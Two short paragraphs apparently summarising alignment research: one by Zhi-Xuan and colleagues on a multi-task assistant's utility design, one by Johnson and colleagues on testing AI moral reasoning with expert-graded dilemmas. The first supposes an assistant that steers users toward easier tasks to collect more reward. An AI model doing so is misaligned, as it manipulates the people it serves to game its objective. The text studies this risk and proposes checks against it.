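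Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a risk in giving a general-purpose assistant one utility function for everything. If the assistant adds up its rewards across tasks, it has an incentive to steer users towards tasks that are easier to complete. They suggest that it could rank outcomes within a task but leave outcomes from different tasks unranked, which would remove that incentive. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. A developer could at least check whether an assistant tries to talk its users into easier requests.

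Johnson and colleagues would start by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people, adding new, detailed dilemmas and having experts grade the reasoning. Some dilemmas would be about the system's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. But they don't expect any test to cover every situation a system will meet, so they want developers to introduce such systems slowly.
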